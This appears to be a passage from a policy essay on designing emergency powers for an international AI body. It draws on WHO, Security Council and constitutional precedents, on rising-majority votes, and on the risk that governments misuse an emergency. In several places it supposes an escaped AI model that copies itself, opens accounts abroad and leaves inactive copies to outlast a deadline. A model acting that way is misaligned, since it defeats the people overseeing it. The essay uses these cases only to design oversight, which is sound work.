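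One of Heath's remedies is to appoint a wider range of advisers. A committee considering whether to suspend servers would need people who know which hospitals and banks depend on them, as well as people who understand the model. Another is to draw out disagreement. During the 2009 pandemic, WHO's director-general circulated a draft of her own statement during committee meetings, and the committee decided by consensus. Heath would instead have each member write down beforehand what they would do, why, and what evidence would change their mind. If the chosen response failed, the body would already have some written alternatives.

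These reforms take time, but Heath warns against what humanitarian workers call the "myth of speed", an exaggerated belief in the value of acting fast. SARS took several months to contain, and long emergencies give officials many chances to correct their first decisions. This warning applies to the search for hidden copies of a model, but much less to the first few hours of an emergency.

### Why some emergency powers become permanent

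Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, argues that this tends to happen in international organisations as well as in states. He describes a sudden "authority leap", in which an organisation exceeds its normal legal limits during a crisis, weakens the checks on its power or the rights of those it governs, and justifies this as necessary. Other scholars had mostly studied how organisations slowly expand their work.

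He gives three main examples. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, WHO warned travellers to avoid affected regions, although states had not authorised it to. Two years later, states wrote many of its new powers into the International Health Regulations. The UN Security Council made laws for every country after the attacks of September 2001, and again in 2004, 2014 and 2017. In the euro crisis, the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF demanded detailed reforms from governments that needed loans, and in 2015 they gained a potential veto over Greek economic legislation. When an Irish member of parliament challenged the new European rescue fund, the EU's highest court upheld it.

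Kreuder-Sonnen thinks international organisations are especially prone to this. Powerful states usually support or at least tolerate an authority leap, and they can later block attempts to reverse it. International law also changes through practice, so other states may come to accept a breach of the rules as a precedent.

Some emergency powers are later scaled back. The UN Security Council put suspected terrorists on a blacklist that froze their assets and gave them no legal remedy. Lawyers, human rights groups and some governments objected for years, and in 2008 the EU's highest court struck down European measures that enforced the list. The Council eventually accepted some limits. The WHO also lost some of its authority after the dispute over H1N1.

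The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both the Council's lawmaking and its blacklist, so their power alone cannot explain the different outcomes. Kreuder-Sonnen offers another explanation in *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, an E-International Relations summary of his book. He thinks an emergency power survives if its defenders can persuade people that it is proportionate. This is easier when the threat still seems serious, the power appears to work and its harms look tolerable. The Council's lawmaking restricted only states, at a time when fear of terrorism was high. The blacklist denied individuals a hearing, and the fear had faded by the height of the dispute, between 2006 and 2012.

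The book tests this explanation on only six cases, and in hindsight the winning argument can easily look more persuasive than it was. But if Kreuder-Sonnen is right, a power to suspend servers could easily become permanent, because it would mainly burden companies and governments, whose losses attract little sympathy, and because fear of AI may last for decades. A power to cut off people's messages would probably meet more resistance.

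Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, in *Securitization and emergency governance in global health*, add that such powers create a slippery slope, because they make it easier to treat the next problem as an emergency too. But if states refuse for this reason to write limited emergency powers for AI in advance, they may get improvised powers with no limits. WHO in 2003 and the Security Council in 2001 went beyond their accepted powers without waiting for new rules, and Kreuder-Sonnen observes that emergency action without such rules tends to be informal and secretive.

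### Rising majorities

Ackerman (2004), an American constitutional lawyer, designed a system to limit how long a national government could hold emergency powers after a terrorist attack. The government could act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature was not in session. It would then need a simple majority in the legislature to continue for two or three months. The threshold would rise to 60 per cent for the next two months, 70 per cent for the two after that, and 80 per cent from then on. Each vote would force a new debate, and eventually a fairly small minority could end the emergency. This would give the government a reason to use its powers carefully. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, in which a simple majority can approve an emergency and its first extension, but every later extension takes 60 per cent.

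Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. He would allow emergency powers only after an actual attack, because security services can nearly always report a serious danger and outsiders cannot check secret reports.

Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, accepts that requiring rising majorities to extend an emergency might end it on time, but thinks this solves only one problem. Ackerman would let the government detain people without reasonable suspicion, and most detentions would probably happen in the first weeks, before the higher majorities applied. By January 2004 the United States had detained more than 5,000 foreigners in its campaign against terrorism, and only three had faced terrorism-related charges. Cole also dislikes giving a minority control over how long an emergency lasts.

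Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, complain that Ackerman leaves the government's powers too vague. They also fear that a country that temporarily suspends its ordinary law will be tempted to forget what it did during that time. Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his own remedy. For example, if politicians exploit panic as readily as Ackerman fears, they have little reason to pass a law that stops them.

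In an AI body with 30 members, rising majorities would require 16 votes to continue a measure, then 18, 21 and finally 24. At the last stage, seven countries could end it. States could combine this with the oil agreement's reversed voting, making a measure easy to start but increasingly hard to prolong. The stages would need to last days or weeks instead of months.

Cole's objections would be at least as strong for an international AI body. Much of the harm from a mistaken shutdown would come in the first days, before anyone had voted. A minority could also end the measures before the search for copies of a model was complete. Ackerman's trigger would exclude an escaped model that had not yet hurt anyone. A better trigger would be an event that others can check, such as a listed model turning up outside its authorised sites.

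### How governments could misuse an AI emergency

Some governments cut communications to protect themselves. In January 2011 Egypt's government shut down almost all internet access during protests against President Hosni Mubarak. A government in the same position today could claim to be containing a dangerous AI system, and an international declaration would make the claim more believable.

Ackerman would ban censorship even during an emergency, partly because an opposition that could not speak freely would vote to end the emergency just to regain that right. An AI treaty could similarly forbid orders that shut down news and messaging services or disconnect a whole population, and require governments to identify the machines they disconnect. The body then could not order an internet shutdown even in the rare case where nothing else would work. That limit seems acceptable, since states could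 still agree to a shutdown separately.

A government could also use an emergency to hold back a rival. If a declaration would take an American company's best model out of use for a week, the US government might put the cost of a false alarm at $10 billion instead of $1 billion, which would raise its threshold for declaring an emergency to about 17 per cent. A rival government might count the same interruption as a gain and favour a declaration however unlikely the danger was. It might also hope to get its own experts inside the company's systems. Even friendly governments can use a power for a purpose other than the original one, as Britain did in 2008 when it froze an Icelandic bank's assets under an anti-terrorism law.

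To reduce the temptation, the body could require evidence from at least one source independent of the accusing government and keep that government's experts off the inspection team. This might delay the response by hours when the only evidence comes from a secret intelligence source. But without a rule like this, the United States and China would have good reason to distrust every report about their own companies.

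A government that can declare an emergency may also be able to get a company to delay a model or hand over data without a formal order, just by mentioning that it could declare an emergency. The US National Security Agency's reported request for a pause in cryptography research may have been justified, but an informal request doesn't have to come with published reasons, an end date or a right of appeal. Companies could abuse the system too. Many of the people who can judge a frontier model work for its developer or a competitor, so they may have a financial interest in the decision. Logging every informal request and disclosing advisers' financial interests would take very little time.

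### What the safeguards cost in time

The Roman Republic separated the person who declared an emergency from the person who gave orders. The consuls could appoint a dictator in a crisis but could not choose themselves, which gave them a reason to resist unnecessary appointments. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators over three hundred years, none of whom broke the six-month limit on their term. In an AI emergency, the handover between two officials might take an hour or two, long enough for a model to open accounts in several more countries. Letting one official suspend servers for 72 hours, and having somebody else decide whether to extend the suspension, would be faster. Nobody would check the first decision beforehand, but it could do only three days of damage before it lapsed.

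Sunset clauses do not delay the initial response, but a measure may expire while the danger continues. Poland's constitution allows a 90-day emergency and one 60-day extension. Ackerman calls this an invitation to lawlessness, because a government that still faces a real danger may carry on without legal authority. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal avoids the problem by making renewal difficult but not impossible. Time limits can also vary with the kind of emergency. In Canada, parliament must renew a declaration after 30 days for a threat to public order, 90 days for a natural disaster and 120 days for a war. For AI, officials would need to search again for inactive copies before each deadline, in case any were waiting for it to pass.

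Written reasons might take half an hour to prepare. The body could give them to the affected governments immediately and publish them later, when they would no longer help an attacker. Ackerman notes that some operational information loses most of its value within a week. The officials who declared the emergency should not decide what stays secret. Ackerman would assign that decision to committees with an opposition majority, and an AI body could use a committee led by countries that had voted against the measure or abstained.

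Ackerman thinks courts are too slow to review the first declaration of an emergency. As a compromise, France requires the president to consult the constitutional court, which publishes its opinion, but allows him to ignore it. A scientific panel could give an AI body a similar published, non-binding opinion within a day, while a short suspension was already in force.

A fuller review after the emergency does not delay the response, but it may slow the next one if officials expect blame for every false alarm. Ackerman would require a public report within a year, from an inquiry with an opposition majority. For AI, reviewers should judge whether a declaration was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, since declarations made under a low threshold will usually be false alarms even when the body applies it correctly. They should also examine cases where the body did not declare an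 emergency, or officials will learn that doing nothing is safer for their careers.

Compensation might even save time, because a cloud company that knows who will pay for a mistaken suspension has less reason to consult its lawyers first. Ackerman would take the money from the responsible agency's own budget, so that it pays for its mistakes. That could make a small international body too timid, so a fund paid for by governments and AI developers would probably work better. Cole objects that paying innocent detainees makes it look acceptable to detain them. This is less of a worry with servers, but no payment can make up for a death in a hospital that loses its systems. Hospitals and other essential services would need a backup before anyone switched off the machines they rely on, and governments can arrange that long before an emergency.
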